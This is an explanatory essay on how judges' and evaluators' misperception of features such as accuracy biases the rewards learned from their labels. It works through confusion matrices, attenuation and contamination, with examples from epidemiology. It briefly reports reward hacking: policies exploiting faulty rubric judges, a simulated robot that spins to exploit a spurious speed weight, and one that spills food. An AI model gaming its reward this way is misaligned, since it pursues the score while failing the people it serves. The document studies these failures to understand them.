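# How misperceived features distort rewards learned over perceived categories

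## What does it mean to learn a reward over perceived categories?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the policy, by giving its outputs numerical scores and shifting it towards outputs that score higher. In a game, the score can come from the rules. No such rules exist for a medical explanation or a piece of advice, so developers train a second system, the reward model, to give each outcome a number that represents how good it is. The reward model learns from labels and scores provided by evaluators, who may be people or other language models. A language model in this role is called a judge.

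Evaluators have to perceive an outcome before they can value it. Someone who wants to reward accurate answers must first judge whether an answer is accurate, and the reward then depends on that judgment. An item's true category is the class it belongs to, and its perceived category is the class a person or model assigns to it. Statisticians have studied the gap between the two for more than a century, calling it measurement error for quantities and misclassification for categories. STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods for observational studies, has produced a two-part guidance document on both. Much of the vocabulary comes from epidemiology, where researchers often want to know how an exposure affects health but have only faulty records of who was exposed.

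### From comparisons to scores

Most preference data consist of comparisons: an evaluator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Turning picks into scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength s, and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B equal to A's share of their joint strength:

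P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models from feedback, derives the form that reward models use. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, s = exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If evaluators compare A with B a hundred times and pick A ninety times, the formula matches that rate when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. Scores of 2.2 and 0 fit as well as 7.2 and 5 because only the difference matters, so a reward model trained this way has no natural zero. The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's pick. With a difference of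 2.2, the loss is about 0.11 when the evaluator picks A and about 2.3 when the evaluator picks B, and no other difference gives a lower average over the hundred comparisons.

The formula doesn't include why evaluators preferred A. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert points out that a single number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the evaluator's culture and the interface used for the comparison. Some of these are features of the answer, and they can affect the score only as the evaluator or the reward model perceives them.

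### Where perception enters the score

A rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt, gives a simple example of a reward over perceived categories. In the version tested in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the sum of the weights. An essential criterion has weight 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose a rubric has one of each, and an answer meets only the essential criterion. Its reward should be 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5. If the judge wrongly credits the important criterion as well, the reward rises to 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85, even though the weights haven't changed. *MetaRubric* (2026) states and tests the assumption behind this kind of training, that higher rewards from the judge reflect better fulfilment of the rubric.

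A concept bottleneck reward model learns both perception and valuation from data. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built one with two parts. The first takes the prompt and the answer and estimates ten named concepts, including correctness, safety and verbosity, giving each an average and a variance. The second takes only the prompt and sets a weight for each concept, since correctness may count for more in a tax question than in a poem. The reward is the weighted sum of the concept estimates. An outsider can therefore inspect perception and valuation separately. However, the concept labels used in training came from a judge built on GPT-4o, so the first part learned to reproduce that judge's perceptions.

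Ordinary reward models have no named concepts. Developers take a language model and attach a linear layer that turns the activations of its final layer (a long list of internal numbers) into one score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes those activations as typically opaque. But *SAFER* (2025) identified features related to safety in a reward model by applying a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as a few active features at a time. It therefore seems reasonable to think that ordinary reward models also score through perceived features, except that nobody has listed the features and an error in one of them isn't visible.

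### The running example

One small example illustrates most of the theory. A judge sorts answers into accurate and inaccurate. An accurate answer has a true value of 1 and an inaccurate one 0, and 80% of the answers are accurate. The judge recognises 90% of the accurate answers as accurate (its sensitivity) and 70% of the inaccurate answers as inaccurate (its specificity). The confusion matrix gives the probability of each perceived category for each true category, with counts for 1,000 answers in brackets.

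| True category | Perceived as accurate | Perceived as inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (800 answers) | 0.9 (720) | 0.1 (80) |
| Inaccurate (200 answers) | 0.3 (60) | 0.7 (140) |

The 60 inaccurate answers that the judge perceives as accurate are false positives, and the 80 accurate answers that it rejects are false negatives. The first column sums to 780, so the share of answers perceived as accurate is 0.78. The judge misclassifies 140 answers, but this share is still close to the true 0.80 because the two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total.

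Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same two error rates in their own illustration, and give the general formula:

share perceived as accurate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

With the numbers above, this is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.78. The two shares agree only when the true share is 0.75. If the true share is lower, the judge makes the set of answers look better than it is, and if it is higher, the judge makes the set look worse.

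The factor in front of the true share is Youden's J, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, traces to Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950. Here J = 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0. A negative J means the verdicts are wrong so often that reversing them would help. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, also interpret J as a scale factor on differences. If one system gives accurate answers ten percentage points more often than another, the gap in the verdicts of a judge with a J of 0.6 will be six points.

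J also has an advantage over accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. In the running example, a judge that called every answer accurate would be right 80% of the time, but its sensitivity of 1 and specificity of 0 give a J of 0. Collot and colleagues report a real case where two judges looked for safety violations in a set where 8.3% of items were violations. The judge with the lower accuracy (0.85 against 0.90) had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49) because it found many more of the violations.

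The running example's J of 0.6 is near the top of the range Fiedler measured, which ran from about 0.09 to 0.67. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marking answers that two smaller models gave to mathematics and biology questions. Stronger judges may well do better, but comparing published error figures with J takes some care. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) scored several judges against the majority vote of three frontier models. On science rubrics, GPT-4o-mini had 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives, and GPT-5 had 4.1% and 2.9%. For each judge, these two figures and the rate of agreement add up to 100%, so they are shares of all marks. On that scale, the running example's judge would have only 6% false positives and 8% false negatives, even though it passes three in ten of the inaccurate answers.

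### Errors that depend on the score

A confusion matrix fully describes a judge only if the chance of an error depends on the true category and nothing else. Epidemiologists' standard terms are nondifferential error, when this condition holds, and differential error, when it does not. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) gives the example of a study of how keeping to an exercise programme affects body weight. Error in recording who kept to the programme is nondifferential if sensitivity and specificity are the same at every true body weight. It is differential if the records are wrong more often, or less often, for heavier people.

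For a reward model, the overall score takes the place of body weight, and a feature such as accuracy takes the place of exercise. Suppose that 100 of the 200 inaccurate answers are fluent and confident and earn high overall scores. The judge correctly marks 50 of these as inaccurate, and 90 of the other 100. Specificity is still 140 out of 200, or 0.7, and the confusion matrix above is unchanged. But the error is differential, because false positives are five times as common among the high-scoring answers.

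Hiding the overall score from the evaluator does not rule out differential error. Van Smeden and colleagues describe people who report their family history of a disease before anyone knows who will fall ill. Those with a strong family history tend to remember it better and are also at higher risk, so the error in their reports depends on the outcome even though the reports came first. Van Smeden and colleagues also warn that cutting a continuous measurement into categories can turn nondifferential error into differential error. This is a concern for any judge that has to give a yes-or-no answer about a matter of degree.

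Some authors use a broader definition, under which the error rates must also stay the same across other variables. This condition can fail, as it does in Fiedler's data. When judging biology answers, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on those written by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on those written by Qwen 2.5 7B, and the interval around the difference excluded zero.

### Classical and Berkson error

When the feature is a quantity, the form of the error matters as much as its size. Under classical error, the perceived value is the true value plus noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the true value. For example, if you step on an imprecise bathroom scale five times, the readings scatter around your actual weight.

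Berkson error is the reverse, with the true value equal to the perceived value plus noise. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* explains that it arises when every member of a group receives the same approximate value, usually the group's average. For example, air pollution studies often rely on a single central monitor for a whole community, as *Impact of exposure measurement error in air pollution epidemiology* describes. Every resident gets the monitor's reading, but the air each one breathes varies around it. A reward model would make the same kind of error if it gave each answer the average quality of all answers from the system that wrote it.

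The spread of the values tells the two apart. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* notes that observed values vary more than true ones under classical error, and less than true ones under Berkson error. With independent noise the variances simply add:

classical: variance of perceived values = variance of true values + variance of noise

Berkson: variance of true values = variance of perceived values + variance of noise

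Errors in a yes-or-no category are neither classical nor Berkson. In the running example, the judge can only err downwards on an accurate answer and upwards on an inaccurate one, so the average error is −0.1 for accurate answers and +0.3 for inaccurate ones. Classical error would average zero for both. Berkson error would require the answers marked 1 to have an average true value of 1, but some of them are inaccurate and none can have a true value above 1 to compensate. Misclassification therefore needs a confusion matrix, whereas a noisy quantity needs only a variance. If the judge gives a probability for each answer instead of a verdict, the error can be Berkson. This requires that 70% of the answers marked 0.7 are accurate, and likewise for every other probability.

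### Misperception, slips and values

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an outcome by how strongly each feature is present in it, and an evaluator by the value he or she puts on each feature. The outcome's true worth is the sum, over all features, of the value times the actual strength. The evaluator's feedback is the same sum with believed strengths in place of actual ones. The evaluator misperceives an outcome when the believed strengths differ from the actual ones, which can happen even when the values are entirely sound. A high mark for a bad outcome does not by itself show that the evaluator misperceived it.

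Their example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. They were right to value grasping but mistaken in thinking it had occurred. The same label would be stored if an evaluator saw the gap between hand and ball but approved because hovering looked elegant, in which case they perceived correctly but valued the wrong thing. It would also be the same if an evaluator saw the gap and meant to disapprove but pressed the wrong key, which is a recording error.

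Statisticians often treat slips and misperceptions together, and van Smeden and colleagues list mistaken data entry among the sources of measurement error. A confusion matrix estimated from the stored labels will include both kinds of error. A slip is about as likely on one video as on another, but evaluators approved of the robot hand because of where it was, and another evaluator watching from the same camera angle could easily make the same mistake.

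Rubric training also has a distinction between misperception and wrong values, which Mahmoud and colleagues call verifier failure and rubric-design limitations. If a criterion requires two things and the judge credits an answer that contains only one, the judge has misread the answer. A rubric that rewards completeness but has no criterion for factual errors will favour long, faulty answers even if the judge marks every criterion correctly.

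## What value does a learner give to a category it sometimes misreads?

Suppose a learner has to work out what accuracy is worth. For each of the 1,000 answers in the running example, it has the judge's verdict, which is sometimes wrong, and an error-free score for the answer's actual worth. The scores might come from checking later whether the people who relied on the answer got the right result. From these data, the learner has to assign one value to "accurate" and one to "inaccurate", which it will then use for new answers that have a verdict but no score.

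### Averaging over what lies behind a verdict

Of the 780 answers that the judge marks as accurate, 720 really are accurate and score 1, and the other 60 score 0. If the learner gives all 780 the same value v, and its training penalises the squared difference between value and score, the total penalty is

720 × (1 − v)² + 60 × v²

With v = 1 the penalty is 60. The penalty is lowest, about 55.4, at v = 720 / 780 = 0.923, which is the average score of the 780 answers. The learned value for the 220 answers that the judge marks as inaccurate is also their average score. Since 80 of them are accurate, that value is 80 / 220 = 0.364. The learned values of the two categories are therefore only 0.559 apart, while their true values are 1 apart.

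Wang and Gustafson (2014), in *On the Impact of Misclassification in an Ordinal Exposure Variable*, give the general rule for any number of categories, which amounts to a mixing formula:

learned value of a perceived category = sum, over all true categories, of P(true category given perceived category) × value of the true category

The confusion matrix gives the chance that an accurate answer gets the verdict "accurate" (0.9), but the formula needs the chance that an answer with the verdict "accurate" is in fact accurate (0.923). Bayes' rule converts one into the other, but it also requires the true shares. The learned values therefore depend on how common accurate answers are, as well as on the judge.

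*Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) derives the two-category version from the law of total expectation, by averaging the mean outcomes of the true categories, each weighted by its probability given the recorded category. This works only if the error is nondifferential, meaning that the accurate answers the judge rejects are worth as much on average as the accurate answers it accepts, and likewise for inaccurate answers. Suppose, as before, that half of the 200 inaccurate answers are fluent and confident, and that these account for 50 of the 60 false positives. Suppose also that each fluent one is worth 0.3 and each of the others −0.3, so that inaccurate answers are still worth 0 on average. The learned values become 0.938 and 0.309, and the gap between them widens from 0.559 to 0.629 although the confusion matrix is the same.

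A reward model trained on comparisons averages choice probabilities instead of scores, which shrinks the gap further. Suppose evaluators can see the true categories, prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one 90% of the time (a score difference of about 2.2), and choose at random between two answers of the same category. If a random answer marked accurate is paired with a random answer marked inaccurate, only the first is accurate in 59% of pairs, only the second is accurate in 3%, and both belong to the same true category in 38%. Evaluators will then pick the answer marked accurate about 72% of the time (0.59 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1 + 0.38 × 0.5), and a reward model trained only on their choices will fit this rate with a score difference of 0.96. That is 44% of the true difference, compared with 56% for a learner that fits scores directly.

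### The same judge, different values

A short derivation shows what the gap depends on. Write π for the true share of accurate answers and p for the share that the judge marks as accurate. By the mixing formula, the gap between the two learned values is

gap = π × sensitivity / p − π × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − p)

Over a common denominator, this becomes

gap = π × (sensitivity − p) / [p(1 − p)]

Since p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity), the difference between sensitivity and p works out as (1 − π) × J, where J is Youden's J. So

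gap = J × π(1 − π) / [p(1 − p)]

If the true values are some other distance apart, this factor multiplies that distance. In the running example, the factor is 0.6 × 0.16 / 0.1716 = 0.559. The next table uses the same judge and changes only the share of accurate answers.

| True share accurate | Share marked accurate | Learned value of "accurate" | Learned value of "inaccurate" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
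| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.429 | 0.034 | 0.394 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.923 | 0.364 | 0.559 |
| 0.98 | 0.888 | 0.993 | 0.875 | 0.118 |

With this judge, the gap peaks at about 0.64, when roughly 60% of the answers are accurate, and falls towards zero as either category becomes rare. In the last row, the judge marks 112 of 1,000 answers as inaccurate, but 98 of those are accurate. A learner would therefore be right to value answers marked inaccurate only slightly less than the others. But someone who mistook the gap for the value of accuracy would conclude that accuracy hardly matters.

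Statisticians call this shrinking "attenuation." *Bayesian models for missing and misclassified variables using integrated nested Laplace approximations* (Skarstein, Bastos and colleagues, 2024) cites a textbook result that a yes-or-no feature recorded with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 loses 20% of its estimated effect. The formula gives this figure when the two categories are equally common, because J is 0.8 and the rest of the expression equals 1. Skarstein and colleagues add that the loss may be worse when one category dominates. If only 10% of the items are truly positive, the formula gives a loss of 51%. A 10% error does much less damage to a continuous quantity, for which they report a loss of only 1%. This fits noise with a standard deviation one tenth that of the true feature, which adds 1% to the variance.

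Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (*Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, 2005) found the same dependence on base rates in simulated studies of 10,000 people. Exposure doubled the risk of a disease, and the records of who was exposed had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. The estimated risk ratio averaged 1.50 when half the people were exposed but only 1.27 when a tenth were, and the mixing formula predicts both numbers.

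Base rates also determine which kind of error narrows the gap more. *Information bias*, a chapter in a 2024 handbook from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, recommends favouring specificity over sensitivity when an exposure is rare, because false positives can otherwise outnumber the few true ones. It recommends the reverse when exposure is common. The running example follows this pattern. With 80% of answers accurate, raising the judge's sensitivity from 0.9 to 1 widens the gap from 0.559 to 0.930, while raising its specificity from 0.7 to 0.8 widens it only to 0.614. With 20% accurate, the same increase in sensitivity widens the gap from 0.394 to 0.455, while the increase in specificity widens it to 0.499. A developer choosing between two judges would therefore want to know what share of the answers is likely to be accurate.

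### Why more data does not help

A larger sample brings an estimate closer to its expected value, but when misclassification makes the records faulty, the expected value is itself wrong. Van Smeden and colleagues list the belief that such errors average out as the first of their five myths about measurement error.

With 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in the running example runs from about 0.49 to 0.63. With 100,000 answers, it runs from about 0.553 to 0.566. The extra answers make the learner much surer of a number near 0.56, but they don't bring its estimate closer to the true gap of 1. They contain the same proportion of false positives and false negatives, so the average for each verdict stays the same.

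Extra data can compensate for a different problem, the loss of precision that measurement error usually causes. But Van Smeden and colleagues report that a study with unreliable measurements may need 50 times as many observations, or more.

### Three categories can change places

With two categories and a J above zero, the gap can shrink but can't change sign. A third category makes a change of sign possible. Suppose harmful, ordinary and excellent items are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and their shares are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The judge's only error is to classify 40% of the excellent items as harmful, perhaps including expert answers about drug overdoses.

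Out of every 100 items, the judge then marks 26 as harmful. Ten of these are harmful and worth 0, and 16 are excellent and worth 1, so the learned value of "harmful" is 16 / 26 = 0.615. "Ordinary" keeps its value of 0.5 because the judge makes no mistakes there. The learner ranks "harmful" above "ordinary" even though the error is nondifferential.

In this example, the order changes when the judge misreads more than 25% of excellent items, because the misread excellent items then outnumber the truly harmful ones. If only 1% of all items were harmful and 40% were still excellent, the threshold would fall to 2.5%. Severe categories are often rare, so I expect a small error rate to do the most damage there.

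In *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, the epidemiologists Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990) constructed examples with several exposure levels in which nondifferential error exaggerated the estimated risk at an intermediate level or reversed its direction. In two further examples, the slope across all levels changed sign, so the risk from a harmful exposure seemed to fall as the dose rose.

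The gap between a middle category and the lowest one can be exaggerated even if the judge never mistakes excellent items for harmful ones. If the judge mistakes a quarter of the excellent items for ordinary ones, the learned value of "ordinary" rises from 0.5 to 0.583 while "harmful" stays at 0, so the gap between them grows. IARC warns of the same pattern, in which risk is overestimated in an intermediate category and underestimated in the highest. It cites a pooled study of silica dust and lung cancer, in which the odds ratios for successive exposure groups were 1.15, 1.33, 1.29 and 1.45. The relation looked fairly flat in the middle, but an analysis of exposure as a continuous quantity found a steady rise. The dip from 1.33 to 1.29 is small enough to be chance, so the study is weaker evidence for the pattern than the arithmetic is.

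A reversal of the whole trend is harder to produce. A year after the 1990 paper, Gilbert argued that its examples depended on systematic errors, and pointed out that measured exposure in them did not rise steadily with true exposure. Weinberg, Umbach and Greenland (1994), in *When will nondifferential misclassification of an exposure preserve the direction*, then proved that the trend cannot reverse if the error is nondifferential, the average outcome only rises (or only falls) with the true exposure, and the average measured exposure rises with the true exposure.

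The example with harmful, ordinary and excellent items meets all three conditions. If the measured ratings are also 0, 0.5 and 1, harmful items average 0, ordinary items 0.5, and excellent items 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. These averages rise, so the trend must survive. A straight line fitted to true value against perceived rating does slope upward, with a slope of 0.37, compared with 1 under perfect perception.

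| Perceived category | Share of items | Value with perfect perception | Learned value, one per category | Learned value, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.26 | 0 | 0.615 | 0.468 |
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.654 |
| Excellent | 0.24 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.840 |

Whether the swap appears depends on the form of the reward model. If the model can fit a separate value for each category, it will rank "harmful" above "ordinary". A model that multiplies a perceived rating by a single weight will keep all three categories in order, but their values will be closer together and it will predict each category less well.

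IARC's summary of the 1994 result leaves out the condition on average ratings and mentions only that the true relation must be positive and monotonic, which is not enough. If the judge took 80% of the excellent items for harmful ones, the true relation would still be monotonic, but the slope would be about −0.10. Weinberg and colleagues also show that a positive correlation between measured and true exposure can't replace the condition on average ratings. In the present example, if ordinary items were worth 0.1 and the judge took 65% of the excellent items for harmful ones, perceived and true ratings would still be positively correlated, but the slope of value on perceived rating would be −0.09.

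### Is the learned value at least a safe underestimate?

Nondifferential misclassification does not always bias an effect towards zero, so a developer can't safely treat the learned value of accuracy as a lower limit. Many researchers have relied on the rule of thumb that it does, which van Smeden and colleagues count as another myth. They accept that the rule has a sound basis in a formula Spearman derived for correlations more than a century ago, but they list many exceptions.

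Differential error and the presence of more than two categories, both discussed above, can bias the estimate either toward or away from zero. Error in a different feature can do the same, which is a concern for any reward model that weighs several features. Jurek and colleagues add that the rule that error biases estimates toward zero assumes exactly nondifferential error, and that small departures can produce substantial bias away from zero. I think this is the most serious objection for language-model judges, because there is little reason to expect their error rates to be exactly equal across good and bad answers.

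Even where the rule holds, it holds only on average. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, distinguish bias, which is a tendency over many repetitions of a study, from the error in one study. They imagine 1,000 exposed people, of whom 100 fall ill, and 1,000 unexposed people, of whom 50 do. The true risk ratio is 2. A test that detects 90% of exposed people, whether or not they fall ill, gives a ratio of 1.83. But a test that is equally likely to detect exposed people in either group could, by chance, detect 92% of those who fall ill and 87% of those who don't, which would give a ratio of 2.04.

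This kind of luck is common when the bias is small. Whitcomb and Naimi simulated 500 datasets of 5,000 people each, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and perfect specificity. In 46% of them, the faulty records gave a higher risk ratio than the correct records did, though usually only slightly higher. Jurek and colleagues simulated less accurate records, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, a true ratio of 1.5 and a disease that affected 1% of unexposed people. The estimate exceeded the true ratio in 19% of their simulations and fell below 1 in 9%, making a harmful exposure appear protective. When the disease was ten times as common, both percentages rounded to zero. For a reward model trained on many answers, chance should therefore matter mainly for rare features.

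Selecting which estimates to keep can turn random error into systematic overestimation. Van Smeden and colleagues note that if researchers keep only the statistically significant effects from imprecise, error-prone data, those effects will tend to be too large. A developer who tried dozens of candidate features and kept those with the largest estimated weights would likewise tend to overestimate those weights.

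Wang and Gustafson prove a weaker version of the rule, that nondifferential misclassification among any number of categories never makes it easier to detect that the categories differ at all, provided that outcomes vary equally within each true category. They show that the spread of the category averages, weighted by how common each category is, cannot increase. In the example with harmful, ordinary and excellent items, the variance of the values falls from 0.103 to 0.041 even though two of them switch order. The slope across ordered categories can increase, however. When Wang and Gustafson simulated six ordered categories with many different confusion matrices, the slope usually shrank but sometimes grew.

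### A good prediction and a poor estimate

The best defence of the uncorrected values is that they are the right predictions when only the judge's label is known. If all anyone knows about an answer is that this judge marked it as accurate, its expected worth is 0.923. Changing the values back to 1 and 0 would raise the average squared error over the 1,000 answers from 0.106 to 0.14. The reversed order can be defended in the same way. If 0 really is the right value for harm, someone choosing between an item marked harmful and an item marked ordinary, with no other information, would do better on average with the one marked harmful.

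The same numbers are misleading when used to estimate how much better an answer would be if it were accurate. The true improvement is 1, but the learned gap is 0.559. The improvement in expected reward is smaller still, because the judge may not notice the change. An accurate answer has a 0.9 chance of receiving a reward of 0.923 and a 0.1 chance of receiving 0.364, for an average of 0.867. For an inaccurate answer, the chances are 0.3 and 0.7, and the average is 0.531. Making an inaccurate answer accurate therefore raises its expected reward by only 0.336, about a third of the true improvement. If accuracy takes effort, or competes with a feature that the judge perceives perfectly, this kind of reward will give accuracy too little weight.

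The learned values are accurate predictions only while the mix of true categories behind each verdict stays the same. If the same judge graded a set in which 20% of the answers were accurate, an answer marked accurate would be worth 0.429 on average, and a reward model that still gave it 0.923 would be assigning more than twice its average worth. Training a policy on the reward can also change the mix, because the policy produces the answers.

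## Why do errors in one feature change the weight given to others?

The learner in the running example receives only the judge's verdict on accuracy. Suppose it also receives each answer's length, long or short, which takes no judgment to determine. Of the 1,000 answers, 500 are long and 500 are short. Length adds nothing to an answer's worth, but 450 of the long answers are accurate, compared with 350 of the short ones. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for both lengths. The learner assigns each combination of length and verdict the average worth of the answers in that combination.

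| Length | Value if marked accurate | Value if marked inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 405 / 420 = 0.964 | 45 / 80 = 0.563 |
| Short | 315 / 360 = 0.875 | 35 / 140 = 0.250 |

Among the answers marked inaccurate, a long one is worth more than twice as much as a short one. With a perfect judge, length would make no difference, because every answer marked accurate would be worth 1 and every other answer 0. The judge's mistakes about accuracy have given length a value, even though nobody misread length.

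### The two-feature formula

When the features are quantities, the size of the effect can be derived. Let X1 be accuracy and X2 be length, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. An answer's score is β1 × X1 + β2 × X2 plus unrelated noise, so β1 and β2 are the true weights. The learner has an exact measure of length, but its only measure of accuracy is W, which is X1 plus classical error. The reliability of W, written λ, is the share of its variance that comes from X1. Since X1 has variance 1, W has variance 1/λ.

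Least-squares regression chooses the learned weights b1 (on W) and b2 (on X2) so that the predicted score has the same covariance with each perceived feature as the actual score does. This gives two equations, one for W and one for X2:

b1/λ + b2 × ρ = β1 + β2 × ρ

b1 × ρ + b2 = β1 × ρ + β2

The second equation rearranges to b2 = β2 + ρ(β1 − b1). In other words, length gains ρ times whatever weight accuracy loses. Substituting this into the first equation gives

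b1 = β1 × λ(1 − ρ²) / (1 − λρ²)

b2 = β2 + β1 × ρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

Suppose accuracy is worth 1, length is worth 0, ρ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. Accuracy then receives a weight of 0.45 / 0.85 = 0.529, and length receives 0.2 / 0.85 = 0.235. Statisticians call the undeserved weight on length contamination. *A method for sensitivity analysis to assess the effects of measurement error* (Agogo, van der Voet and colleagues, 2016) uses a matrix that converts true weights into learned ones, with attenuation on its diagonal and contamination everywhere else.

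Contamination disappears if the learner observes accuracy without error or if the features are uncorrelated. *CARMO* (2024) proves a version of the second case for any number of features. If every feature is independent of the true reward, the best linear predictor gives them all zero weight. If reliability is 0, the learner can't observe accuracy at all, and omitted-variable bias makes the weight on length β2 + β1 × ρ, or 0.5 in the example.

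### Why a control does not remove the problem

The learned weights make sense as a way of guessing accuracy. If an answer's length is one unit above average, the best guess from length alone is that its accuracy is 0.5 above average. Perceived accuracy should then move the guess, but only part of the way, because some of any surprise is noise. After taking length into account, the true variance of accuracy is 0.75 and the noise variance is 0.667, so the guess should move by 0.75 / 1.417 = 0.529 of the surprise. The full guess is

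0.5 × X2 + 0.529 × (W − 0.5 × X2) = 0.529 × W + 0.235 × X2

Length has a positive weight because it carries information about accuracy that is missing from W. For a learner whose only goal is to predict scores, using length is correct because it improves the predictions.

Including length in the regression makes the weight on accuracy worse, even though researchers often add a suspicious correlate as a control. With perceived accuracy alone, the weight would be 0.6 because of the ordinary attenuation of a single noisy feature. Adding length lowers it to 0.529 because length accounts for some of the real variation in accuracy but none of the noise.

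Controlling for perceived accuracy removes only part of the spurious weight on length. The weight falls from 0.5 to 0.235, so 47% of it remains. Even with a reliability of 0.9, 13% would remain.

Agogo and colleagues warn of the same problem in nutrition research, where a food with no effect on health can appear to have a sizeable one even after adjustment for a badly recorded confounder. They studied fruit and vegetable intake and mortality among 46,758 smokers, with self-reported smoking as the confounder. Errors in reported smoking, however, had little effect on the estimate for fruit and vegetables when they were weakly correlated with errors in reported intake, and a larger effect when the correlation was strong. The researchers had to assume a range for this correlation because no study had measured it.

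### Comparisons, and errors in both features

In a reward model trained on comparisons, the features are differences between two answers, so ρ and λ must describe those differences. Reliability can be lower for differences than for single answers. If the true accuracies of two answers to the same prompt have a 0.5 correlation and the errors are independent, subtraction cancels some of the true variation but none of the noise. A reliability of 0.6 for single answers then becomes 0.43 for the difference.

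The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model then shrinks the weights again. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, explain that the linear theory holds approximately for logistic models, and give a closer approximation based on the similar probit curve. In this example, the closer approximation divides both weights by the square root of 1 + 0.35 × β1² × v, where β1 is the true weight on accuracy and v is the variance in true accuracy that the perceived features leave unexplained (here 0.353). If β1 is 3, the linear formula gives accuracy a weight of 1.59 and length a weight of 0.71, and the logistic correction lowers these to about 1.09 and 0.49. Length still has 44% as much weight as accuracy, so rescaling the reward would not remove the bias.

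Collecting more comparisons would not help either, for the same reason as with a single feature. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study Bradley–Terry rewards whose features come from an imperfect model of a hidden state. Their bound on the error in the weights has one term that shrinks with more comparisons and another that depends on how wrong the features are.

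If the learner misreads both features, the weights depend on how the errors are related. Suppose length also has a reliability of 0.6 and its errors are independent of those in accuracy. Length is then a less useful substitute for accuracy, so its weight falls from 0.235 to 0.132, and the weight on accuracy rises slightly to 0.560.

Correlated errors can reverse the sign of a feature's weight. For example, clarity could replace length as the second feature, also with a true weight of 0 and a reliability of 0.6. A judge who forms a good overall impression of an answer may overrate both its accuracy and its clarity. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same as the true features, clarity gets a weight of exactly 0. If they have a correlation of 0.8, clarity gets −0.117, because a high mark for clarity now suggests that the judge overrated accuracy too. Keogh and White note that error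 in several features can bias a weight in any direction.

### Hidden and irrelevant features in simulated robots

Robot simulations allow a cleaner test than text because the experimenter knows the true reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a true reward to label pairs of robot trajectories, trained a neural network (the reward model) on the labels, and then trained a robot to maximise its output. In one task, a robot arm had to feed a patient with a spoon. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model's inputs included every feature that the true reward used, but only 4.0% of the time when they left out what happened to the food.

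The robot still brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth, but it spilled the food. The reward model had put more weight on one component of the distance between spoon and mouth, which does matter. It had also put more weight on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, which don't affect the true reward in this case. A robot trained on the true reward with the same partial view succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information harmed the reward model, not the robot's ability to do the task. This is close to the case where λ is 0, with the visible features taking on the weight of the hidden ones.

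Tien and colleagues' experiments with irrelevant features are harder to interpret. In a reaching task, the reward model received every relevant feature, along with distractors such as the arm's joint angles and speeds. After training on 52,326 comparisons, it ranked 96.6% of new pairs correctly. But a robot trained on its scores reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. The first robot folded its arm and spun, because speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data and spinning produced extreme speeds. Performance improved almost linearly as they removed the distractors.

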